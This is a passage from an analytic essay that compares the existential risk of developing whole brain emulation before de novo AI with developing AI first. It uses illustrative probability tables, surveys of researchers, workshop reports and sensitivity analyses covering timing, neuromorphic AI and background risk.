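| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.005% | Emulation first |

In the rows marked "Depends on e", emulation first is safer if the emulation step carries a 1% risk, but AI first is safer if that risk is 5%. The typical AI researcher is in one of these rows, so Bostrom's view holds for them only if they think creating emulations would be fairly dangerous.

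With e at 5%, Bengio, Hinton at the top of his range, and the researchers' mean all fall less than one percentage point short of the 21% threshold. If emulations halved the AI risk, the threshold would drop to 9.5%, and everyone from Hubinger down the table should prefer emulation first. If emulations cut the risk by 5%, only Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy should.

The required fall also depends on whether we use the researchers' median or mean. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is a better summary for someone who gives every respondent's view equal weight. With e at 5%, the required fall is 79% using the median and about 21% using the mean, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

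These orders follow from the estimates and the assumed values of e and the fall. The people in the table may have quite different views of emulation, or none.

### Pessimism that does not help the case

The case for emulation first looks very strong in the bottom rows. Someone who puts a at 95% and e at 5% needs the risk of the AI transition to fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point, to 94.7%. It may seem that emulations would help at least that much.

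But this person may have put a at 95% because they think nobody can control a superintelligence. In that case, fast emulated researchers would fail to solve the problem even with their thousands of years of work. If the second-step risk (s) stays at 95%, the total risk is 95.25%, so emulation first is slightly worse. It reduces the chance of survival by a twentieth, from 5% to 4.75%.

The required fall is so small partly because it is measured as a change in risk. The required proportional change in the chance of survival is the same for pessimists and optimists. Humanity survives the emulation-first path with probability (1 − e)(1 − s), so for the two orders to be equally safe, (1 − s) has to be 1/(1 − e) times (1 − a). With e at 5%, emulations have to raise the chance of surviving the AI transition by 5.3% of its original value, whatever a is. The next table compares three ways of measuring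 the help that emulations have to give, using illustrative figures and again setting e at 5%.

| AI-first risk (a) | Required fall in risk | Required rise in the chance of survival | Required rise in the odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 20% | 21% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

A pessimist has a huge advantage only if emulations would remove the same percentage of the risk whatever its size. If emulations would instead multiply the odds of survival by a fixed factor, as in the toy model of racing projects, the pessimist's advantage is much smaller, and nearly all of it comes from the risk rising out of the low range. Raising the risk a from 50% to 95% only reduces the required increase in the odds of survival from 11% to 5.6%.

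Suppose there is a 90% chance that controlling superintelligence is impossible, so that humanity fails whichever technology comes first. In the remaining 10% of cases, the problem is difficult but solvable, and going straight to AI carries a 50% risk. The overall risk of going straight to AI, a, is then 95%.

If emulations halve the risk in the solvable case, s is 92.5%. With e at 5%, the chance of survival rises from 5% to 7.1%, so emulation first is clearly better. If emulations cut the risk in the solvable case by only 5%, the chance of survival falls slightly below 5%, and AI first is better. The break-even cut is 5.3%, the same as for someone with an a of 50% and no hopeless cases.

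The hopeless cases therefore make no difference to the choice, because creating emulations neither helps nor hurts in them. Someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 95% because they have come to suspect that the problem is impossible has no more reason than before to favour emulation. They would have more reason if their estimate rose because they think today's researchers are too rushed or too few, since extra thinking time could help with that.

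Much of the pessimism in 2026 seems at least partly of the second kind. Hubinger wrote that his company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. That leaves open the possibility that better or longer research could succeed. Christiano's warning was also about building superintelligence without more robust alignment, rather than about building it at all.

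Someone can be nearly certain that AI will end in doom and still think a solution is possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a global ban on advanced AI because they regard superintelligence as almost certain to kill everyone. But according to Bostrom, they seem to favour building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay, and have suggested a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. People with this view could estimate a at very close to 100% and still expect s to be much lower once more capable minds are in charge. Emulated copies of exceptionally able researchers might serve a similar purpose, though Yudkowsky and Soares would not necessarily choose emulation over genetic enhancement.

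Pessimism about people gives less support to the case for emulation first. Someone who expects the AI transition to fail because governments are reckless and companies are greedy should expect similar behavior from emulated officials and executives. Their estimate of a is high, but s may be nearly as high, and e could also be high.

### What an optimist would have to show

For someone who puts the AI risk, a, at 5%, emulation could hardly be safe enough to be worth developing first. If emulations would cut the AI risk by a fifth, to 4%, the emulation step can carry a risk of at most 1.04%. The limit is 2.6% if they would halve the AI risk, to 2.5%, and 0.26% if they would cut it by a twentieth, to 4.75%.

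The risk might be below 1%, but that would be very hard to establish. If superorganisms, takeover, changed values and war were independent and equally likely to cause existential catastrophe, each could have at most about a one in 400 chance of doing so. If there were a 25% chance that one group would gain control of the world, no more than about one in 25 of those takeovers could end in existential catastrophe, even with no other danger. There are no past cases to learn from, and testing a few well-behaved emulations would provide little evidence about what happens when millions of copies compete.

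The benefit of succeeding would also be small. If the AI risk a is 5%, the emulation risk e is 1%, and developing emulation first cuts the AI risk from 5% to 4%, the total risk falls by only about 0.04 percentage points. Even if emulation were perfectly safe, the total would fall by only one percentage point.

An optimist might answer that whatever makes AI fairly safe would make emulation safe too. If governments can usually manage dangerous technologies, then e should be low for the same reason that a is low. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's verdict. Someone who puts e at 0.5% and a at 5% needs a to fall by only about a tenth, the same as someone who puts them at 1% and 10%. An optimist can therefore consistently prefer emulation first if they are even more optimistic about emulation than about AI.

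Whether optimism about AI extends to emulation depends on the reason for it. Someone may expect AI to be safe because engineers can design it to be understandable and correct its faults before anyone relies on it. That gives them no reason to be equally confident about a copied brain that nobody designed. For the superforecasters, whose estimate converts to an a of 0.48%, even a 20% fall in the AI risk would justify emulation first only if creating emulations had less than about a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe.

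## Why a better order may still not justify speeding up emulation

The EA Forum author who judged the danger of an emulated person well worth accepting, given the danger from AI, also thinks that research towards emulation does more harm than good. These views are consistent because a funder can't choose which technology comes first. Someone who could would only have to compare the total emulation-first risk (T) with the AI-first risk (a). Paying for brain research makes emulation somewhat more likely to come first, but the same research may help people build AI, bring superintelligence closer, or lead to a third technology that is worse than either.

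### The workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute's two-day workshop in 2011 considered whether to speed up emulation. It used expert elicitation, asking informed people for their probabilities and combining the answers. The institute's report on the workshop gave "a roughly 14% chance of win" if de novo AI came first.

A "win" might mean only the outcome the participants hoped for, rather than any future that avoids an existential catastrophe. Some of the other 86% could then be disappointing futures that still kept most of their value. In an online discussion of the report in 2012, Wei Dai wondered whether the participants had instead counted partial successes as wins, such as an AI that fills the universe with pure pleasure. Dai noted that he and Vladimir Nesov both seemed much more pessimistic than the group.

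On either reading, the 14% would seem to favour emulation first. If every future without a win were a catastrophe, a would be 86%, and with an emulation-step risk (e) of 5%, emulations would need to cut the AI risk by 0.9%. If a quarter of those futures were acceptable, a would be 64.5%, and emulations would need to cut the AI risk by 2.9%. These calculations are illustrative, and the participants may have thought the emulation step much riskier than 5%.

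The group still advised against accelerating emulation. The most important tiebreaker was timing, because work on emulation would, if anything, lead to superintelligence sooner. The participants thought this would, other things being equal, reduce the chance of a win. The word "tiebreaker" suggests that the other considerations had not pointed clearly either way. The report called the advice a current best guess and noted many shortcomings in the design of the elicitation.

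A small effect on timing can outweigh a large benefit from changing the order, because research that arrives too late to change the order may still speed up AI. Suppose a research programme brings emulation first in 2% of the futures where AI would otherwise have come first. In the earlier example, with a at 20% and T at 14.5%, the risk in each of those futures falls by 5.5 percentage points, which is an average benefit of 0.11 points across all the futures. In the other 98%, AI still comes first, but perhaps a little sooner. If the lost preparation time raises the risk there by just over 0.11 points, the programme does as much harm as good.

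Dai asked whether the same argument meant that humanity should not accelerate de novo AI either, and another participant in the discussion confirmed that it did. The workshop's advice was therefore not an endorsement of developing de novo AI first. Dai also thought the advice allowed for speeding up particular topics within emulation research.

The harm from an earlier date depends on why someone is worried. Nesov pointed out, in an argument about AI theory, that if catastrophe is inevitable, moving it closer doesn't change the probability that it happens. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would therefore expect a few years' haste to reduce safety little, although people would lose those years of life. They would expect a much greater loss of safety if they thought the problem was solvable but slow to solve.

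### The neuromorphic detour

Brain research might also produce neuromorphic AI before anyone can emulate a whole brain, and the workshop report considered this likely. One reader questioned this because, although models of single neurons will certainly come before emulation, getting from neurons to a mind might be about as hard as getting from transistors to one. Another reader answered that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers will probably also be able to simulate some of the brain's simpler subsystems before the whole.

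This reply seems right about parts of the brain, but it doesn't show that simulating a few parts would produce a powerful mind. Opinion was divided in January 2011, when the Future of Humanity Institute asked people how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation; 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by the brain; and 12 expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

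Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three, and Eth agreed. A system that borrows more from the brain is messier, so it is harder to give it the values its makers choose. A faithful emulation is at least as messy, but it already has compassion and other human values, insofar as the original person had them. Eth drew the result as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as a machine becomes more brain-like, reaches its lowest point at neuromorphic AI, and rises steeply near a complete copy.

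Let n be the probability of existential catastrophe if neuromorphic AI comes first, including any danger from later transitions. Suppose that funding raises the chance of emulation first by x and the chance of neuromorphic AI first by y, and that both increases come out of futures in which de novo AI would have been first. The funding then removes x(a − T) of risk and adds y(n − a). It lowers the total if

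x/y > (n − a)/(a − T)

If a is 20%, T is 14.5% and n is 30%, the right-hand side is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. To lower the overall risk, the funding has to be more than about 1.8 times as likely to bring emulation first as to bring neuromorphic AI first. If it added six percentage points to the chance of emulation and two to the chance of neuromorphic AI, the overall risk would fall by 0.13 points. If it added three points to emulation and two to neuromorphic AI, the risk would rise slightly, even though emulation first would still be the safer order and its chance would have risen more.

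The next table gives the break-even ratio for other illustrative values, with a fixed at 20%.

| Total emulation-first risk (T) | n = 25% | n = 30% | n = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% (e = 1%, AI risk halved) | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 14.5% (e = 5%, AI risk halved) | 0.91 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 18.3% (e = 5%, AI risk cut by 30%) | 2.9 | 5.9 | 12 |

In the bottom row, emulation first is safer by only 1.7 points, so even a small chance of the detour can cancel the benefit. In the 2011 poll, emulation got two votes for every three that brain-inspired AI got. If funding raised the chances of the two technologies in that proportion, the ratio would be 0.67, which is high enough only in the top left cell.

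Pessimists about AI have less to fear from a detour into neuromorphic AI, because it can't be much worse than what they already expect. Even if neuromorphic AI were certain to end in catastrophe, the break-even ratio would be only 2.6 with a at 90% and T at 86.2%, compared with 14.5 in the example with a at 20% and T at 14.5%.

Eth supported speeding up emulation only if this didn't raise the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first. That is stricter than the formula, which allows some increase if the chance of emulation rises enough. But applying Eth's rule doesn't require an estimate of n.

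### Copying a brain without understanding it

The ratio of x to y presumably depends on what kind of research is funded. In March 2019, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, held an online workshop on this subject. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, opened by warning that emulation research might reveal the insights needed for a superintelligent AI that nobody would otherwise have built. Koene and Anders Sandberg discussed this and concluded that it wouldn't necessarily happen, because engineers might copy the neurons without learning what algorithms the neurons carry out.

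If they are right, a funder can favour scanning over modelling. Faster microscopes and machines that slice brain tissue bring emulation closer, but an AI company could do little with them directly. A theory of how the cortex learns would be far more useful to the company.

Eth's proposal rests on a similar distinction, that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain while emulation requires more detail. Eth therefore wanted to speed up the development of nanoscale neural probes, hypothetical sensors small enough to record activity inside the cells of a living brain. Eth doubted that scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons would be enough for emulation, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and may look different outside a living brain. The designers of a neuromorphic AI could skip many of these details and substitute their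 own algorithms.

Probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI, as Eth acknowledged. But Eth expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together and de novo AI to arrive at a quite different time, so a few years' help would be more likely to change the order of the first two than to move either past de novo AI. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 40 years, emulation in 43 and de novo AI in 60. Probes that brought emulation forward by ten years and neuromorphic AI by five would put emulation first. If de novo AI were only ten years away, it would come first with or without the probes.

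The EA Forum author doubts that anyone can separate copying from understanding in practice. Long before researchers had a complete emulation, they would have partial ones, meaning software that captures some of what makes brains powerful, or the tools to make such software. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would be one example. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, so a project would probably pass through many partial successes and might never get beyond them. AI companies, which specialise in finding uses for pieces of intelligence, would use whatever worked. The author thinks that solving the whole problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad and is much more likely.

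Some made-up probabilities show how this could outweigh the benefit of a better order. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of bringing emulation first, a 45% chance of stalling after producing useful pieces, and a 50% chance of producing nothing that matters. If success lowers the risk by 5.5 points, the project is harmful on average if the leaked pieces raise the risk by more than about 0.6 points.

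A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, and Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed confidentiality at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop. The EA Forum author thinks a large project is unlikely to prevent leaks for the many years it would need. Another safeguard would be to copy everything or publish nothing, without trying to extract general principles. The author expects this to fail too, since researchers would need simplified models to make progress, and a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one. Researchers could also leave out the slow cellular changes involved in learning. The result might behave like a person for a minute, but the author thinks it would be only about as useful as a current language model.

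The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. That may be correct, but it means the lack of harm so far can't count as evidence against the argument. The author also claims no expertise in neuroscience, and is somewhat sympathetic to the view that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, is helpful on balance. The disagreement with Koene and Sandberg is therefore mostly about whether scanning could ever be enough to finish an emulation.

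Recent plans suggest that it could not. Freeman and Schons's *Human vs. Machine & Launch of the 2025 WBE Report* marked the release of a status report on the field, which recommends starting with small animals and combining complete wiring diagrams with recordings of activity throughout the brain and experiments that disturb it. Researchers would use this data to build models that predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, because detailed recordings from a whole living human brain will probably never be possible.

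A funder who paid only for scanning might therefore end up with a map that nobody can run. But a model that predicts a neuron's electrical properties from its shape is far from a method for building intelligence. The danger is greater when researchers fill the gaps by training a network until the whole system performs well. Researchers set some parameters in roughly this way for two prominent 2024 models of parts of the fruit fly's brain, matching behaviour in one and training on a task in the other. Koene and Sandberg's reply doesn't cover such work, because training for performance can produce a useful algorithm whether or not the brain uses it.

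### Bostrom's four conditions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the combination of views that might lead someone to favour speeding up emulation. Such a person would

- be very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for de novo AI;
- not worry too much about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or a world of several competing powers;
- think that emulation and de novo AI would arrive at about the same time by default;
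- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The timing condition matters because extra funding can change the order only if it speeds up emulation by more than the gap between the two arrivals. If emulation would arrive thirty years after AI and a crash programme saved ten, AI would still come first. If emulation would arrive first anyway, the programme would be unnecessary.

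The timing seemed much less certain in 2014. According to the Foresight Institute, people in the older debate usually assumed that emulation would take a long time but were very unsure when AI would arrive. By the institute's 2023 workshop, many had come to expect human-level AI sooner, and Thiergart had cut her estimate for the emergence of dangerous AI from ten years to five.

In 2026 de novo AI is far ahead of emulation. It already does some of the work people wanted emulations for, such as designing and running safety experiments, and no emulation can do anything comparable. Neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, a large advance on the roundworm's 302 neurons. But the fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

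A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that only about 1% of roundworm neuron pairs with correlated activity are connected by a synapse. Some of the other pairs may be linked indirectly through other neurons. But Bentley also cited molecular evidence that many chemical signals travel between cells that share no synapse, and a scan of the wiring would miss these. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist, complained at the same meeting that other speakers had ignored glial cells, for which there are few good computational models.

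Some specialists are much more optimistic. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028. He thought that scanning every synapse would take up to a year and cost less than $100 million, and that the kind of neural network behind language models could learn to interpret the scan. Another group at the workshop proposed a brain model that would include non-neuronal cells, and expected the complete version to take fifty years. With estimates this far apart, nobody can rule out early emulation, but a funder who needs it to arrive before superintelligence is relying on the most optimistic ones.

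The wide gap in timing makes emulation very unlikely to come first, and probably makes a separate neuromorphic route unlikely to come first too, but AI developers could still use a discovery about the brain immediately. If a research programme now has only a 0.2% chance of changing the order, its expected benefit in the running example is 0.011 percentage points, and an equal increase in the danger of AI would cancel it. The workshop's 2011 objection may therefore be stronger now, unless AI itself speeds up emulation a great deal.

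The conditions are also hard to meet together. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic enough to meet the first condition, but the very long delay they want is incompatible with the last. That conflict largely disappears if governments can stop AI development while emulation research continues.

### What supporters of emulation now propose

Supporters were aware of the timing problem when about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire in May 2023. The Foresight Institute listed three conditions for the strategy to work: human-level AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants did not agree on whether the neuroscience would help AI developers more than it helped safety.

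The most ambitious project at the meeting aimed to upload a mouse for about $10 million without first working out how its brain works. Researchers would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, then train a neural network, constrained by the known layout of a mouse brain, to behave like that mouse. They would test the network against the living mouse on new tasks and against a scan of the mouse's wiring. This might be much quicker than modelling every cell, but it relies heavily on training for performance, so it carries the danger the EA Forum author describes. It could also produce a convincing imitation of the mouse that works quite differently inside.

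Other groups made more modest proposals. The winning group, chosen by a vote of the participants, wanted to compare methods of imaging brain tissue, at a cost of $5,000 to $50,000. The second-place group wanted to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, check that the copy had kept a memory, and then work up to more complex systems. These projects would do little to help an AI company, and they would help people who haven't decided whether to speed up emulation by giving them a better idea of how long it will take. The prizes for the top three groups were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, so they could hardly have changed whether emulation or AI arrives first by themselves.

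The third prize went to a plan to use brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine, for AI safety. The group proposed running many experiments at once, each costing under $1 million, and then concentrating on the approaches that worked. The Foresight Institute's follow-up meeting in Berkeley the next year included these interfaces in its title alongside emulation, but *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) still presented the aim as changing the order in which technologies arrive. An interface that helped people supervise AI, however, would be useful even if de novo AI came first, so a case for funding it doesn't have to rest on T being lower than a.

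Two participants in the 2019 workshop doubted that emulation could keep up with AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and several organisations working on existential risk, compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. According to Wiley, Tallinn also worried that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and thought an engineered system would be better. Salamon's argument for emulation only requires emulations to stay competitive long enough to make the next transition safer. But if investors agree with Goertzel, most of the money will keep going to de novo AI. Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of human-level AI.

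A halt to AI development would change this calculation. Under the hypothetical global moratorium in the 2026 memo on emulation, emulation would have to arrive before the halt ended, rather than before today's AI companies reached superintelligence.

Bostrom's condition about close timing would still apply, but to the date when AI development resumed. Suppose emulation would take 30 years at the normal pace and 15 with a large programme. If the halt lasted 20 years, emulations would exist by its end only with the programme. A 10-year halt would be too short even with the programme, and a 40-year halt would be long enough without it. Since nobody could know in advance how long the halt would last, the programme's value would depend on the chance that it lasted between 15 and 30 years.

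The halt would also have to cover neuromorphic AI. If it banned only the training of large models, brain research would be an obvious way around it, and some of that research is already aimed at AI. The EA Forum author cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's "core algorithm". If such companies could keep working during the halt, the first new kind of mind might well be neuromorphic. If the halt stopped them but let emulation projects publish, they could use the published results as soon as the halt ended.

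The author allows that racing for a complete emulation might be worth the danger if Flourish or a similar group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a catastrophic AI with them. A project that filled in the remaining details of a human brain would then have little left to leak.

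## How the verdict changes when the numbers are uncertain or linked

The running example, with a at 20%, e at 5% and s at 10%, gives an emulation-first total (T) of 14.5%, so emulation first is safer by 5.5 percentage points. All three inputs are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain. The example also leaves out some dangers, such as a nuclear war while the world waits for emulation. Fairly small changes can make AI first the safer order. The calculations below are illustrations unless a source is named.

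### Changing one number at a time

Each extra point of e or s adds slightly less than a point to T, so either risk could rise by about six points before the margin is gone. That rise would more than double e but increase s by only a little over half. The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input.

| Input varied | Range | Total emulation-first risk (T) | AI first becomes safer when |
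|---|---|---|---|
| e | 2.5% to 10% | 12.3% to 19.0% | e is above 11.1% (outside the range) |
| s | 5% to 20% | 9.8% to 24.0% | s is above 15.8% |
| a, with s fixed at 10% | 10% to 40% | 14.5% | a is below 14.5% |
| a, with s always half of a | 10% to 40% | 9.8% to 24.0% | a is below 9.5% (outside the range) |

Lowering a to 10% while leaving s at 10% reverses the verdict, but it assumes that emulations no longer reduce the AI risk. Someone who expects emulations to halve that risk should also lower s to 5%, and emulation first is then still safer by a quarter of a percentage point. For that person, only s can change the verdict within this range, because they might be wrong about the halving.

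A factor of two is too narrow a range for e, though, since people's estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten. If e were 25%, T would be 32.5%. Much smaller errors in e and s are enough to change the verdict if both go in the same direction. With e at 7% and s at 14%, each 40% higher than in the example, T is just over 20%.

It also matters which average a person uses for e. Suppose they think e is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 25%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 10.3%, and T must be calculated from the mean because it rises linearly with e. That makes T 19.3%, so nearly all of the 5.5-point advantage disappears, even though their median is still 5%.

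### Two equally likely worlds

Even means can mislead if the risks are linked. A civilisation with reckless governments and careless companies would probably handle both emulation and AI badly. Suppose someone thinks that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, with these risks:

| World | a | e | s | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Incompetent | 70% | 30% | 60% | 72.0% |
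| Average | 40% | 16% | 32.5% | 39.5% |

Emulation first is slightly safer on average, at 39.5% against 40%. But if this person had put the average e and the average s into the formula, they would have got

16% + 84% × 32.5% = 43.3%

and concluded that AI first was safer.

The formula can also be written as T = e + s − es, where the last term subtracts the overlap between the two risks. The overlap is 18% in the incompetent world and 0.1% in the competent one, so it averages about 9%. Multiplying the average of e by the average of s gives an overlap of only 5.2%, which overstates T by nearly four points.

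The verdict is still very fragile. Emulation first is better by 3.1 points in the competent world and worse by 2 points in the incompetent one, so it is better overall only if the chance of being in the competent world is above 39%. In this example, AI should come first in the incompetent world even though AI risk is high there, because emulations cut that risk by only a seventh and creating them is very dangerous.

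One risk can also be higher when the other is lower. A monopoly on emulation might make a takeover more likely but give careful researchers more time to work on AI. Suppose e is 8% and s is 4% under a monopoly, while e is 2% and s is 16% if many groups have emulations. If the two cases are equally likely, the average risks are again 5% and 10%, but the true T is 14.7%, not 14.5%. The correction is small because neither risk varies much, whereas it was large in the two-worlds example because both risks varied by more than a factor of ten.

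### What survival reveals

The shortcut went wrong because s is the risk among futures that survive the emulation step, and those futures are not a random sample. The competent world survives that step 98% of the time and the incompetent world 70% of the time. Among the survivors, the chance of being in the competent world rises from 50% to 58%. The average s for them is

58.3% × 5% + 41.7% × 60% = 27.9%

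and using this figure instead of 32.5% gives the correct total of 39.5%.

Only part of the difference between 40% and 27.9% is a benefit of having emulations. If emulations did nothing to make AI safer, the AI risk would stay at 10% in the competent world and 70% in the incompetent one. The average among survivors would still fall to 35%, because more of the incompetent worlds would already have failed. Somebody looking back after the emulation step might credit emulations with a five-point improvement, even though they would have raised the total risk from 40% to 45.4%.

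Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, pointed out that the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so a group's risk can follow a different pattern from that of any of its members. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe an imaginary trial in which half the patients have an undiscovered gene that makes them five times as likely to die in any short period. The death rate among untreated survivors falls over time because the patients with the gene die sooner, although no patient's own risk changes.

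The example also has a drug that halves everyone's risk. After five units of time, 27% of surviving patients on the drug have the dangerous gene, compared with 12% of untreated survivors. The drug has kept more high-risk patients alive, so it looks less effective if doctors compare only the survivors.

A safer emulation step could have the same effect. If better precautions cut e in the incompetent world from 30% to 10%, more incompetent worlds would reach the AI transition, and the average s would rise from 27.9% to 31.3%, even though T would fall from 39.5% to 35.5%. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that comparing the chances of surviving to a given time may be better than comparing death rates among survivors. For the two orders, that means comparing a with T rather than with s.

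Survival can still be useful as evidence if people act on it. One model in Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing uses safety tests in a similar way. The risk of a new AI system is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. For example, a single pass before any further safety work would lower the expected risk from 50% to about 20% without making the system safer. The tests help because the decision-makers in the model launch sooner after passes and keep working after failures.

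A narrow escape during the emulation transition might similarly persuade people to delay AI, which would be a real benefit of emulation and would lower s within the incompetent world. Merely getting through the transition is weaker evidence and might make the survivors overconfident.

### The risk of waiting

Emulation might also take much longer to develop than AI. The waiting risk, w, is the probability of existential catastrophe from other causes during the extra time that the emulation-first order takes. With this risk included, the total becomes

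w + (1 − w)T

A risk of 0.1% a year for 30 years adds up to a w of about 3%, which raises the total from 14.5% to 17.1%. The two orders are equally risky when w is about 6.4%. Reaching that level would take 66 years at 0.1% a year, or 30 years at about 0.22% a year.

Published estimates suggest that 0.1% is a fairly cautious assumption. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used the philosopher Toby Ord's figures to add up the risks other than AI. The total was about 0.003% a year for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, and about 8% over the century for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology. If that 8% were spread evenly, the combined rate would be a little under 0.09% a year.

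Background risk may not be spread evenly over time, because much of it would come when particular technologies arrive. Delaying superintelligence adds the risk of engineered pandemics only if the extra years include dangers that the world would otherwise have avoided. McAleese noted that superintelligence might prevent these dangers if it came first, but that hurrying to build it would leave less time to make it safe.

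Forecasters have given lower figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Subtracting each group's median estimate for AI leaves roughly 0.6% and 3% for other causes, or at most about 0.04% a year. This is only a rough check, since medians don't subtract exactly and extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe.

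There are also reasons to expect a higher rate. Bostrom thought that if death rates changed sharply around the time human-level AI became possible, they would probably rise, because AI could help people make bioweapons or bring on a major war. A world that had nearly built superintelligence and then waited decades for emulation might be more dangerous than the world has been in the past few decades.

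Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, gave a more speculative reason. Astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, so at least one step between an ordinary star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, the danger is probably something that comes before AI rather than a superintelligence that takes over and spreads, since such a machine would be as visible as its makers. But the hard step could well be in the past, such as the origin of life, and an AI might destroy a civilisation without colonising space. The argument supports taking unknown dangers seriously, but it doesn't provide a rate for them.

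### How long the wait might be

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated when emulation might arrive. Each of 100,000 runs drew random values for how detailed a brain model has to be, how much a project can spend on computing, how fast computers improve, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrived in a run once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

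The median date was 2064 among runs in which emulation arrived, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20% of runs, computers never became good enough. Older data on computing costs gave a median of 2059 but raised the share of failed runs to 51%. When Sandberg instead assumed that computing would follow a steady exponential trend, the median moved to 2115. He warned that the results largely reflected his own guesses about the inputs.

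Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and de novo AI would follow soon after emulation. At a waiting risk of 0.1% a year, Sandberg's dates would change the running example as follows:

| Emulation arrives | Extra years | Waiting risk | Total emulation-first risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 23 | 2.3% | 16.4% |
| 2064 | 34 | 3.3% | 17.4% |
| 2080 | 50 | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| 2115 | 85 | 8.2% | 21.5% |

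Emulation first still has the lower combined risk for most of the dates in Sandberg's main range, but it has the higher risk if the exponential trend is right. These dates don't account for AI speeding up brain research, which could greatly shorten the wait.

The length of the wait is also linked to e, since a short wait might mean a more dangerous emulation step. Emulations could multiply much more suddenly if neuroscience or scanning, rather than hardware, is the last part to be ready. Hardware came last in 56% of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, and emulation tended to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning came last.

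### If the AI-first order waits too

A fair comparison allows extra time for both orders, AI first and emulation first. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Such a delay would give people more time to make AI safe, even if nobody was working on emulation. Sandberg's main simulation gave emulation only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, so AI would very probably still come first.

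If both orders involve the same wait, the waiting risk w affects them equally and can't change which is safer. The verdict then depends on how much of the fall in AI risk from a to s comes from emulations and how much from the extra time. In the running example, the AI risk falls by ten points. If four of those points come from 30 more years of ordinary research, the AI risk for AI first after the same wait is 16%. With a 3% waiting risk, the total risk is 18.5% for AI first and 17.1% for emulation first. If six of the ten points come from the extra time, the total for AI first drops to 16.6%, which makes it the safer order.

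McAleese guessed that each year of research might lower AI risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50% in 2022. At that rate, six years of delay would be enough to make AI first safer than emulation first in the running example. The guess was very rough, and safety research might quickly run out of easy problems. But someone who thinks time alone would help this much should look for ways to delay AI, rather than count the effect of a delay as a reason to build emulations.

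Bostrom summarises an earlier model as saying that the best time to stop waiting is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the chance of a safe AI transition is 80% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the only aim is to avoid existential catastrophe, waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when progress is slow.

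### If de novo AI never follows

So far, s has allowed for the chance that the second transition never happens. To separate the two, let q be the chance that it does happen, and let s now mean the risk if it does. Then

T = e + (1 − e)qs

With q at 50% and the other numbers unchanged, T falls from 14.5% to 9.75%. Even if emulations didn't make AI any safer, so that s stayed at 20%, emulation first would still be the safer order as long as q was below 79%. The required 21% fall would then come entirely from the chance that nobody ever builds de novo AI.

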